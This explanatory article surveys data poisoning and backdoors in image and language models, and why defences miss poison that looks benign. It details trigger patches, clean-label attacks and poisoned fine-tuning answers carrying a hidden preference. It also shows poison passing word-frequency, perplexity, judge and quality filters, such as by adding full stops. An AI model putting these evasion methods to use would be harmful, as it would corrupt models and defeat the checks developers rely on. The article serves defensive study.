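# Why backdoor defences and data filters struggle with poisoned data that looks benign to the model

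## Poisoned data, backdoors and the ways an example can look benign

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves after training. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because whoever trains it will fit it to data that includes the attacker's examples. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a word or a topic. Researchers have built many tools for finding poisoned examples, but most of them look for data that is harmful, unusual or bad for training, and they work least well on poisoned data that is none of these.

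### How training turns examples into behaviour

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Its training data consists of examples, each of which pairs an input (a picture, say) with a label ("horse"). The loss on an example measures how wrong the model's current output is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the listed label, which comes to about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

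minimise (1/n) · Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

At each small step of the search, the training program takes a random handful of examples and computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that, with the usual loss functions, examples the model gets wrong affect these steps more than examples it already gets right. This matters for poisoning because a few examples that the model keeps getting wrong can change it considerably.

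A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Near the end of a well-trained classifier, pictures of horses tend to have similar representations, so the last layer can assign the label with a simple rule. One family of defences inspects these representations rather than the pictures.

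Large models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous, mostly uncurated body of data, from which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set with a particular purpose, such as prompts paired with the kind of answer a developer wants. Poison can enter at either stage, and clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove an earlier backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) backdoored a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network averaged 74.9% accuracy on Swedish signs, but 61.6% when the signs carried the old trigger. For a network that had never been backdoored, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

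### A patch on one picture in a hundred

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues poisoned a random 1% of them, or 500 images, by adding a small red square to each and setting its label to class 0, "airplane". About a tenth of the 500 were already airplanes, so roughly 450 ended up with a wrong label.

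The 450 poisoned pictures show frogs, trucks, ships and so on, and have little in common besides the square. The network learns to label any picture with the square "airplane" because that is the easiest way to lower the loss on them. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of this data set. The more poisoned pictures a half contained, the more strongly the model trained on it favoured the false label on other pictures with the square. Its output on clean pictures did not change.

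Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model has normal accuracy on images without the trigger. In experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that backdoored networks had error rates on such images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network, while one version mislabelled over 99% of images with the trigger as intended. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

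Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. For the red square, they add the square to test pictures that don't show airplanes and measure the share that the model labels as airplanes.

A detector's performance is measured by its true positive rate, the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. In a simple check, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, ran it over a set of 50,000 that contained 100 patched and relabelled ones, and manually inspected the pictures with the highest loss. The top 300 included about 20 poisoned pictures, many of them obviously mislabelled. If all 300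 count as flagged, the true positive rate is about 20% and the false positive rate is about 0.6% (280 out of 49,900).

### Three senses of "benign"

Anyone who looks at a picture of a frog labelled "airplane" can see that the label is wrong, so attackers have reason to prefer clean-label poison, in which the label or answer is correct, or looks correct, for its input. Such poison is surprisingly hard to make work. When Turner and colleagues put the patch only on pictures that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class patched, the success rate passed 50% for just one of the classes. If a network can recognise a bird from its shape, training does little to make it learn the patch. The researchers did get working backdoors from pictures that were harder for a network to recognise but still looked correctly labelled to a person.

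Such a picture is benign in the sense that its content looks harmless and correct to a reader, who may be a person or, for text, a language model acting as a judge. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives an even plainer example from a poisoned text fine-tuning set, in which a prompt asks what an API is and the answer reads "A software intermediary." That answer is harmless, but the answers in the set came from a model instructed to favour the United Kingdom, and other models picked up the preference when the researchers fine-tuned them on the set.

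An example can also look benign statistically if it is typical, meaning that its representation lies among those of ordinary examples of the same kind. A patched picture labelled "airplane", for instance, may end up in the middle of the clean airplanes. Many defences assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples occupy different regions of a model's representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that the assumption holds for a varied set of earlier attacks, but also produced attacks for which it fails. Being atypical does not show that an example is poisoned either, since a clean photograph of a rare dog breed may lie far from the other dogs.

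The last sense has to do with what an example does in training. It may help the model learn the intended task, or at least do no harm. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, give this a formal definition. Let ε(S) be the average error on a set S after training on a random fraction of S, and let ε(S | T) be the average error on S when the random fraction comes from S and another set T mixed together. Then T is compatible with S if

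ε(S | T) ≤ ε(S)

or, in words, if mixing T into the training data leaves the model at least as good on S. A sharp, correctly labelled photograph of a bird is compatible with other bird pictures in just this way.

Jin and colleagues measured this quantity for both kinds of image poison. Patched airplanes labelled "bird" lowered accuracy on clean airplanes and left accuracy on the other classes about the same. Clean-label poison raised accuracy on its own class, apparently because the network learned something real from the altered pictures, but it lowered accuracy on the other classes enough to reduce overall accuracy. Whether an example "helps" therefore depends on which clean data the defender uses to measure accuracy. A defender who checked only the clean-label poison's own class would have concluded that the poison was good training data.

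### Passing one test and failing another

The three properties do not always occur together in practice. In one comparison, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 with relabelled trigger pictures, ran several published filters over the data, retrained, and measured accuracy on test pictures with the trigger added. Without a defence, accuracy was 19.9%. Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, which both look for suspicious groups or outliers among the representations, left it at 19.7% and 20.2%. A filter by Jin and colleagues that looks for incompatible data raised it to 86%, about the same as on clean pictures. The poisoned examples had visibly wrong labels and a measurable bad effect on training, but the two statistical filters still missed enough of them to leave the backdoor intact.

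With clean-label poison the pattern partly reversed. The labels would have looked correct to a human inspector, but Spectral Signatures, another filter on representations, raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 41.9% to 85.6% in a test with 5% poison. With the same filter, accuracy had reached only 31% against the relabelled pictures. Results like these vary with the network and the attack, and a miss by one detector does not prove that the poison was typical in every model's representations. But passing one test is little evidence that the data would pass the others.

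The text poison from *Phantom Transfer* is troublesome because it got past all three. Draganov and colleagues tried word-frequency filters and a language-model judge, including versions with knowledge that no real defender would have. The best result on any of their four main data sets came from a judge given a full description of the attack and its target, and it caught only 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The ordinary versions of the two filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so poisoned answers were flagged no more often than clean ones. Four filters on representations did no better. When trained on the data that each one let through, GPT-4.1 Mini (an OpenAI language model) still named the United Kingdom in 30% to 36% of answers to questions about its favourite things, compared with almost never after clean training. The data also taught the model to answer briefly, which was its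 stated purpose.

Some of this evidence overstates how typical the poison was. Every example in those sets came from the poisoned source, so a detector that looks for an odd minority had no clean majority to compare it with. The representations also came from a separate text-embedding model, and those of the model being trained might have looked different. The researchers could see nothing wrong in the samples, but they did not formally test human readers. The informed judge's low detection rates are harder to explain away, because it had been told what to look for and still found very little.

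### Where a defender can act

Someone who trains a model on a data set they received and must decide whether to trust the result can intervene at several points. Each intervention depends on an assumption about what poison looks like or does, and each requires a different kind of access.

| Stage | What the defender can do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Trace where examples came from; read, score and filter them | The data set, and for some filters a small trusted sample or a trial training run |
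| During training | Change the procedure so that a small group of examples has less effect | Control of the training run |
| After training | Question the model, look inside it for signs of a backdoor, retrain or otherwise repair it | Queries are enough for questioning; inspection and repair need the parameters |

The distinction between the table's first two rows is less sharp than it looks. Filters based on latent separability first train a model on the suspect data to get its representations, and the filter by Jin and colleagues trains repeatedly on shrinking subsets. These filters count as "before training" only because nobody intends to use the trial models.

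A defender's access depends on what they took from others. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares three arrangements. A defender who adopts an outside data set but trains the model themselves is best placed, since the attacker controls only the data. If training is outsourced, the attacker also controls the training run, though the defender can still examine and modify the returned model. If the model comes from a third party, the defender may have no data to inspect and, if the supplier offers only an interface, may only be able to send queries and screen the inputs.

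A defender's level of access also limits what they can achieve. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish detecting that a backdoor exists from reconstructing its trigger, repairing the model, and certifying that no attack of a given kind can succeed. A defender who can only query the model might detect a backdoor but be unable to repair the model.

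Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences from different stages against each other on language models and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. They also found that entirely benign fine-tuning samples could weaken a model's safety training, even with no attacker involved. This is another reason not to assume that harmless content will have a harmless effect.

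The people who could realistically insert poisoned data include insiders on data-collection teams and outsiders who buy expired web domains or edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. In a face-recognition experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, found that an insider would need to insert about 50 pictures among 600,000. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the image collection LAION-400M would cost $60, though they knew of no real attack on data of that scale. By January 2026, people were openly trying to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty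 code to AI companies' crawlers.

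## Choosing the assumption a defence will rest on

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even a well-engineered defence has to assume something about what poison looks like or does. Without an assumption about the clean data or the attack, they say, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature of the data.

### From outliers to features

The argument starts from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from partly corrupt data. In its standard problem, most of the data comes from a known kind of distribution and an adversary chooses the small remainder. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the average height of adults. Heights roughly follow a bell curve, so a few invented entries can't move the average much unless they lie far from the rest. The statistician can remove entries of four metres and leave in invented entries of 1.7 metres, which do little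 harm.

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that researchers have almost no formal account of how image data sets are distributed. Without a description like the one available for heights, there is no agreed standard for when a picture is too strange. The harm also doesn't depend on strangeness the way it does for heights, since a picture that looks entirely ordinary can still help teach the model a backdoor.

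The researchers therefore treat a trigger as a feature, meaning any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains a small red square". In the data, both features appear in some pictures and tend to go with a particular label. One of them is a backdoor because somebody intended it to be, and the pixels don't record that intent. A program that caught every possible trigger would have to flag natural features too.

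Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on the altered dataset leaned towards "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in hats are rare but plausible, and the labels were correct. The hats were only somewhat realistic, so a careful reviewer might have caught them, though better editing could make them harder to spot.

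In their other example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". This is a backdoor by most definitions, but nobody tampered with the training data, so a defence has no poisoned images to find.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural triggers like the tennis ball are common. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report that adding a certain patch of 25 by 25 pixels to hummingbird pictures made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of them as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak, so the classifier was responding to a real difference between the two birds.

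Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one network assign 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single wrong class. A film-review classifier changed its output on 90% of test reviews when the researchers inserted the word "tomatoes". They attribute most of these vulnerabilities to the composition of the training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes natural triggers in language models for program code and suggests a similar cause, shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a superficial cue that happens to predict the answer in its training set.

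Natural triggers make it harder to scan finished models for backdoors. In one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by a US intelligence research agency, Liu and colleagues judged that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers hard to tell from planted ones. The scanner ABS, like the earlier Neural Cleanse, looks for a small patch that makes a model change its answer. Planted triggers in that round covered up to 3,200 pixels, and when ABS searched for patches of that size, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the clean models. Limiting the search to small patches produces far fewer false alarms but can miss the large planted triggers.

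EX-RAY reduces the problem by comparing the features in a suspicious patch with the features that separate the two classes. If they largely match, as with the junco's beak, it treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from ABS but raised the rate of missed backdoors by 0% to 30%. EX-RAY can separate natural triggers from planted ones without contradicting Khaddaj and colleagues because it adds an assumption, that a planted trigger consists of features other than those that distinguish the classes, which an attacker could violate by planting junco beaks.

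Whether to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones depends on the decision being made. Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. In the earlier *EX-RAY* paper, several of the same researchers argued for keeping them apart because a false alarm leads people to blame a model's creator for something inevitable, and because users may want to repair or cautiously use a model that they would discard if someone had sabotaged it. For a person screening a data set, a trigger's origin matters much more when judging the supplier than when judging whether the trained model is safe to deploy.

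Ordinary objects can also serve as planted triggers. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) found in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that public image collections already contain enough photographs of, for example, jeans alongside guitars and motorcycles for jeans to work as a trigger if an attacker mislabels those photographs. A person checking the labels could notice the errors, but the photographs are genuine and contain no added pattern for a detector to find.

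### What the argument proves

The hat and tennis ball examples illustrate the argument but don't prove it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) provides a theorem. In its setup, a fair coin decides whether a set of N training examples stays clean or has some share replaced by backdoored ones. A detector must work out which happened, and guessing is wrong half the time.

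The detector gets more help than any real defender has, namely complete knowledge of the clean distribution. The attacker's distribution must also differ from the clean one almost completely, with a small number β setting how much the two may overlap. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. If there are only K possible examples, a detector that keeps its error rate to α or less in every case needs at least

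N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (βK − 1) · log(1/2α) )

For large K this grows like the square root of βK. To see why, suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from K possibilities, while the attacker secretly picks a random fraction β of those possibilities and draws only from them. Each poisoned example looks ordinary on its own. The only sign of tampering is that exact repeats appear sooner than they would in clean data. As in the birthday problem, these repeats become likely only after roughly √(βK) draws.

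With an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, the formula requires at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for images like those in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten. Pichler and colleagues also prove that reliable detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough relative to the amount of data.

The theorem is stronger than the argument about hats in one respect, because it holds even if the detector knows the clean distribution perfectly. In other respects it is further from practice. It covers every possible pairing of clean data and poison, and K counts every possible grid of pixels, nearly all of which are meaningless noise. It also requires only that poison differ from clean data, not that training on it produce a working backdoor. Real attackers need a working backdoor, which limits what they can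 do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a trade-off between how well a backdoor poisoning attack succeeds and how easily a defender can detect it.

The theorem rules out a universal detector, one that works without any assumption about the attacker, but a detector that makes such assumptions can still be useful. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in specific scenarios, but they object that many published methods leave their assumptions unstated. Khaddaj and colleagues reach a similar position and choose an assumption tied to the attack's success, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

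### What a defender can add

A defender often knows things that the pixels don't show, such as where the data came from. If a trusted photographer and an anonymous uploader supply identical pictures of a cat in a hat, a defender can tell them apart by a record of their origin, but not by analysing the images. NIST recommends keeping such records for training data and checking that nobody has altered the data since. Draganov and colleagues also recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the trained model.

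A defence based on provenance depends on the source being trustworthy, and a web domain can change hands while its address stays the same. The provenance record also has to include whatever distinguishes poisoned data from clean data. Draganov and colleagues generated their poisoned answers and their clean comparison set with the same models and user prompts. The only difference was a hidden instruction to favour a target, so a record that named the model but left out the instruction would have been identical for both.

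Developers can also use their knowledge of the task. A hat has no bearing on whether an animal is a cat, so if adding one changes a classifier's answer, the classifier has a fault, whoever caused it. Developers then don't need to tell planted features from natural ones, but they do need to think of testing hats. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that defenders borrow existing methods for making models ignore misleading correlations, and notes that only a few studies have approached backdoors in this way.

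Finally, a defender can guess how the attack works. *SCR* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) assumes that the attack has a single target class and shifts the representations of poisoned examples in a common direction. It also assumes that the defender has a few trusted examples, by default 30 pictures per class. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data. For each suspect picture, the method finds the weighted average of trusted representations from the same class that is closest to the picture's own representation, and subtracts that average. The remainder is the part that the trusted pictures don't explain. A single large remainder is weak evidence of poisoning, since the picture may just be unusual. The method therefore looks for a class in which many remainders point the same way, much more strongly than in other classes, and flags the pictures that lie far along that direction.

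Yang and colleagues tested this on three image collections, with up to twelve attacks on each, including clean-label ones. On every collection, their method flagged an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures and less than 2% of the clean ones. After they removed the flagged pictures and retrained, the average attack success rate fell below 1%. At those limits, a defender with 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned, would catch about 498 poisoned pictures and discard about 990 clean ones, which many defenders would accept.

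This strong result depends heavily on added assumptions, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem. Suppose a class contains many genuine cats in hats, but the 30 trusted cats are all bareheaded. The genuine hats could then leave the same kind of shared remainder as planted ones. An attack with many target classes would also weaken the comparison between classes. The main comparison included only attacks that worked on more than 80% of triggered inputs, so it doesn't show how the method handles weaker ones.

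### Could a trigger be impossible to work out?

Even if triggers can pass for natural features, an attacker cannot use the labels of poisoned data to install a rule that nobody else could reconstruct, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves. Such a rule would be like a digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. If training on the attacker's labelled examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, then that training procedure is itself a way of learning the rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

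Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the secret was designed to be computationally hard to learn.

This result makes the picture less bleak, but it gives little help to someone screening a new data set. The proof covers poison in which only the labels carry the rule, so it excludes inputs that an attacker has optimised. The defender also needs examples already sorted into triggered and untriggered, which usually come from probing the model or investigating an incident. Finally, the result concerns reconstructing a trigger, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

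*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that are statistically undetectable even to someone who can read all the parameters. In that setting, the attacker creates the model, so a defender can avoid this threat by training the model themselves.

### The main assumptions compared

Most defences rest on one of six assumptions about poisoned data. RONI, in the table, is an older method that drops a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy.

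| Assumption about poison | Defences that rely on it | Access needed | Benign-looking poison that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its content is harmful or odd | Word-frequency filters; human or language-model judges | The data | Correct, harmless answers that carry a hidden preference |
| Its representations lie apart from clean ones | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, SCR | The data and a model trained on it; for SCR, also trusted examples | Correctly labelled pictures whose representations blend into their class |
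| A small or simple trigger causes the behaviour | Trigger reconstruction, such as Neural Cleanse and ABS | The model's parameters and usually a few clean inputs | Pictures in which an ordinary object, such as a hat, is the trigger |
| The model learns it unusually fast or strongly | Filters on training loss; detection of the strongest feature | The data and one or more trial training runs | Poison with no more effect than a natural feature |
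| It does not help the model learn from clean data | Incompatibility clustering, RONI | The data and repeated training; for RONI, also a trusted test set | Clean-label pictures that also teach something real |
| It is too scarce to outvote clean data | Certified voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | The data and control of training | A harmless-looking data set in which most examples carry the same trait |

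The choice depends partly on what the defender has access to. Someone without trusted examples, for instance, cannot use SCR as designed. The defender also has to guess how much poison there is, because each assumption suits a different amount. NIST notes that data filters work better when poison makes up a relatively large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks, whereas voting works only when poison is scarce. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many natural features a classifier needs appear in only a few examples, so voting, which ignores whatever is scarce, will lose some of them along with the poison.

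Combining defences helps when an attack violates one defence's assumption but satisfies another's, though each extra filter discards some clean data. Two filters that each wrongly flag 2% of clean examples could together remove up to 4%. The poison made by Draganov and colleagues is a harder case because it violates the assumptions about content, representations and scarcity at once.

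## Filtering examples by content and quality

The least demanding way to screen a data set is to examine the text itself before training on it. This assumes that poison contains something a reader could object to, such as a strange word, a dangerous instruction or a badly written answer. Each type of filter checks for a different flaw, so one can miss poison that another catches easily.

### Counting words

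The simplest filter removes every example that contains a word from a list, which means someone has to guess the words in advance. A word-frequency filter finds them by comparing the suspect data with reference text. In the version that Draganov and colleagues used, each word w gets the ratio

r(w) = f(w, suspect) / ( f(w, reference) + 1/N )

where f is the word's share of all the words in a data set and N is the size of the reference set. The 1/N prevents division by zero when a word never appears in the reference. Suppose one word in every thousand of the suspect data is "BadMagick", and a million words of reference text don't contain it at all. Its ratio is 0.001 divided by 0.000001, or 1,000. A word that is equally common in both sets has a ratio of about 1.

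The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a cut-off. Draganov and colleagues chose the lowest cut-off at which no more than 5% of the examples in a separate clean set contained a flagged word.

This works very well against made-up trigger words. In a control test on a published backdoor data set that used "BadMagick", the filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. But it also reacts to harmless differences in subject or style. On the researchers' own data, which consisted of very short answers, it reacted to code formatting and flagged a brief summary of Mark Twain's life.

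### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a piece of text is for a language model to predict. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text x of L tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/L) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If a ten-token sentence has nine tokens like that and one strange token with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to 59, which a filter could easily detect. In a 500-token answer, the same strange token raises it only from 20 to about 20.4, because the formula averages over the whole text.

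A defender who filters by perplexity has to choose a cut-off. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi text, sets it at the 95th percentile for clean sentences, so the filter removes about 5% of clean data. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *PoisonForge* that backdoors with rare tokens as triggers are vulnerable to perplexity filters.

Perplexity filters can miss fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of a filter that used GPT-2, an early language model, to compute perplexity on three data sets. The poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three. The gap was largest for a collection of tweets, where the medians were 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. At a false positive rate below 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one data set and none in the other two.

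A filter could instead remove the text that is easiest to predict. This would have worked fairly well on the tweets, where a random poisoned input had lower perplexity than a random clean one about 90% of the time. On multiple-choice exam questions, the figure was only 59%, not much better than chance. A defender doesn't know beforehand whether to remove the most or the least predictable text, and removing the most predictable would tend to discard the most fluent clean text.

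In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned worked solutions to reasoning problems and found it ineffective. The poison left the questions unchanged and the final answers correct, so checking the answers against a key would not have exposed it either.

### Safety classifiers and language-model judges

A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe according to a list of prohibited subjects. A language-model judge is more flexible because a defender can specify what to look for in ordinary language. The judge is usually a general-purpose model that receives instructions and one example at a time, then outputs whether to remove that example.

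Draganov and colleagues used a two-stage judge. GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, first reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples together and describes any suspicious themes. It then goes through the data one example at a time and flags those that match. In the oracle version, a full description of the attack replaces the first stage.

In control tests on other researchers' attacks, the standard judge caught every example in the "BadMagick" set, as did the word-frequency filter, but the judge also flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger. Draganov and colleagues attribute those flags to examples that were objectionable for other reasons, so counting them all as errors would somewhat overstate the judge's error rate.

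Both filters were also tested on two data sets designed to make a model generalise from narrow material. One contains facts about Adolf Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona. The oracle versions of both filters caught all of this poison, with almost no false alarms. On the other data set, known as "Israeli dishes", the word-frequency filter caught nothing and the judge caught everything. This is probably because the poison doesn't depend on words that are unusually common in the data, whereas a judge can recognise a theme however it is worded. But the judge had been told about the attack, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would have found the theme unaided.

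Chaudhari and colleagues had less success with judges that checked whether reasoning was consistent. These judges detected a meaningful share of the poisoned solutions only at high false positive rates, because the poison left the core reasoning intact.

### Selecting for quality

Many developers already filter their data for quality, because models learn more from good text. Selectors such as DataMan and QuRating score text on properties such as writing quality and educational value. To make this practical on a large data set, a smaller model can learn to imitate a language model's ratings. The developer then keeps only the highest-scoring text. These filters aren't designed to detect poison, but a defender might hope that poisoned text tends to be low quality and so gets removed too.

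In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality filtering makes fine-tuning data safe. They mixed 100 problem examples with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers written by people. They then removed the examples with the lowest DataMan scores and fine-tuned chat models on the rest. One group of 100 problem examples contained openly harmful instructions with compliant answers. Two others contained harmless-looking Dolly examples that earlier methods had singled out as likely to weaken a model's safety training.

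The researchers gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests and had another model rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, scored 1.13. The results for that model were as follows, with two figures where there were two harmless-looking sets.

| Share of all data removed | Openly harmful examples kept | Harmless-looking examples kept | Harm score with openly harmful data | Harm score with harmless-looking data | Harm score with clean data only |
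|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100%, 100% | 4.42 | 2.35, 2.51 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 30% | 95%, 98% | 3.92 | 2.35, 2.28 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 6% | 88%, 83% | 2.50 | 1.97, 2.36 | 2.28 |
| 70% | 6% | 88%, 83% | 2.33 | 2.07, 1.86 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 0% | 32%, 39% | 1.87 | 1.89, 2.05 | 1.65 |

When the selector removed 30% of the data, only six of the 100 openly harmful examples remained, and the model was not much worse than one trained on clean data. Most of the harmless-looking examples survived because their scores fell in the same range as those of ordinary good data. The number that survived stayed the same between 30% and 70% removal, even though the selector removed another 800 examples. Many examples probably had tied scores, so the way the researchers broke ties may have affected these figures.

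Strict selection can increase the share of problem data. Removing 90% of the examples leaves only 200, of which 32 or 39 come from the harmless-looking set. That is 16% to 20% of the training data, up from 5% at the start. In another test, a selector called Superfiltering increased the share of openly harmful data because it removed clean examples faster.

The harm scores are less alarming than the retention figures. Fine-tuning on clean Dolly data alone raised the model's score from 1.13 to 2.25, and adding the harmless-looking sets made little difference. At 90% removal, the models trained with those sets scored somewhat higher than the one trained on clean data, but this gap was small or absent for the other two models tested. Training only on the harmless-looking examples did much more damage, with scores of 3.08 and 3.46. So quality selection fails to remove such examples, but a small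 number of them among clean data may do little harm. Li and colleagues also show that an attacker who optimises examples for a quality selector can get harmful data past strict selection.

To see why well-written data might weaken safety training, the researchers compared gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's parameters. Some high-scoring examples pushed in similar directions to openly harmful ones, especially in the model's lower and middle layers. The training steps on retained examples also mostly opposed the direction that would have preserved safe behaviour. The quality score measures properties of the text, not its effect on the parameters. The gradient similarity is only a correlation, and the researchers describe it as a possible explanation.

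They also prove a simple limit on any quality score. Suppose that turning a clean example into a poisoned one changes its score by no more than δ. Then, for any cut-off τ,

share of poisoned examples scoring at least τ ≥ share of clean originals scoring at least τ + δ

If poisoning never changes an example's score by more than half a point, for instance, and 60% of the clean originals score at least 4.5, then at least 60% of the poisoned versions will pass a cut-off of 4. This holds however the score is calculated. A better selector helps only if poisoning lowers its scores by more.

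Many quality filters for web data don't check whether the content is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected output from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. They found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A public pipeline for preparing code as training data nevertheless kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. The researchers also tested the output of a crawler tarpit, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% passed the filters at first, but 91.9% passed once the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. They conclude that these pipelines filter documents by their format. A careful reader could have found many of the errors in the code, so the Poison Fountain samples are benign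 only by a rather low standard.

### Order and cost

These filters have no standard order, but it makes sense to arrange them roughly by how much computing power they need. Reading a random sample of the unfiltered data should come first, because a theme is easier to notice before other filters have removed half the examples. Word counts come next, since they take almost no computing power. Perplexity requires a small language model to process every example, and a safety classifier usually requires a larger one. A full language-model judge needs the most computing power, so it should run last, on only the examples that remain.

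Combining filters can also increase the loss of clean data. Suppose a defender runs the word-frequency filter and the judge from Draganov and colleagues, which flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, along with a perplexity filter that removes 5%. The total loss is 7.8% if the flagged examples overlap as much as possible and 16.4% if they don't overlap at all. For 50,000 clean examples, that is between 3,900 and 8,200. The loss might hardly matter when fine-tuning on a large general collection, but it could matter for a small specialised set, particularly if the filters tend to remove examples on unusual subjects.

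Quality selection is a poor choice if the only aim is to remove openly harmful material. DataMan removed 94 of the 100 harmful examples, but it also removed 506 clean ones, or 27% of the clean data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 87 of the same 100 and none of the 200 harmless-looking examples. A developer who wants the quality gains should therefore also run a safety classifier and check the composition of the remaining data.

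### A hundred poisoned maths examples

The control tests used attacks with a recognisable theme or trigger. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) provides a harder test, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones, all about mathematics. The poison was meant to make the finished model reveal questions other people had contributed to the training data. Every example was relevant to the task, and none contained anything harmful.

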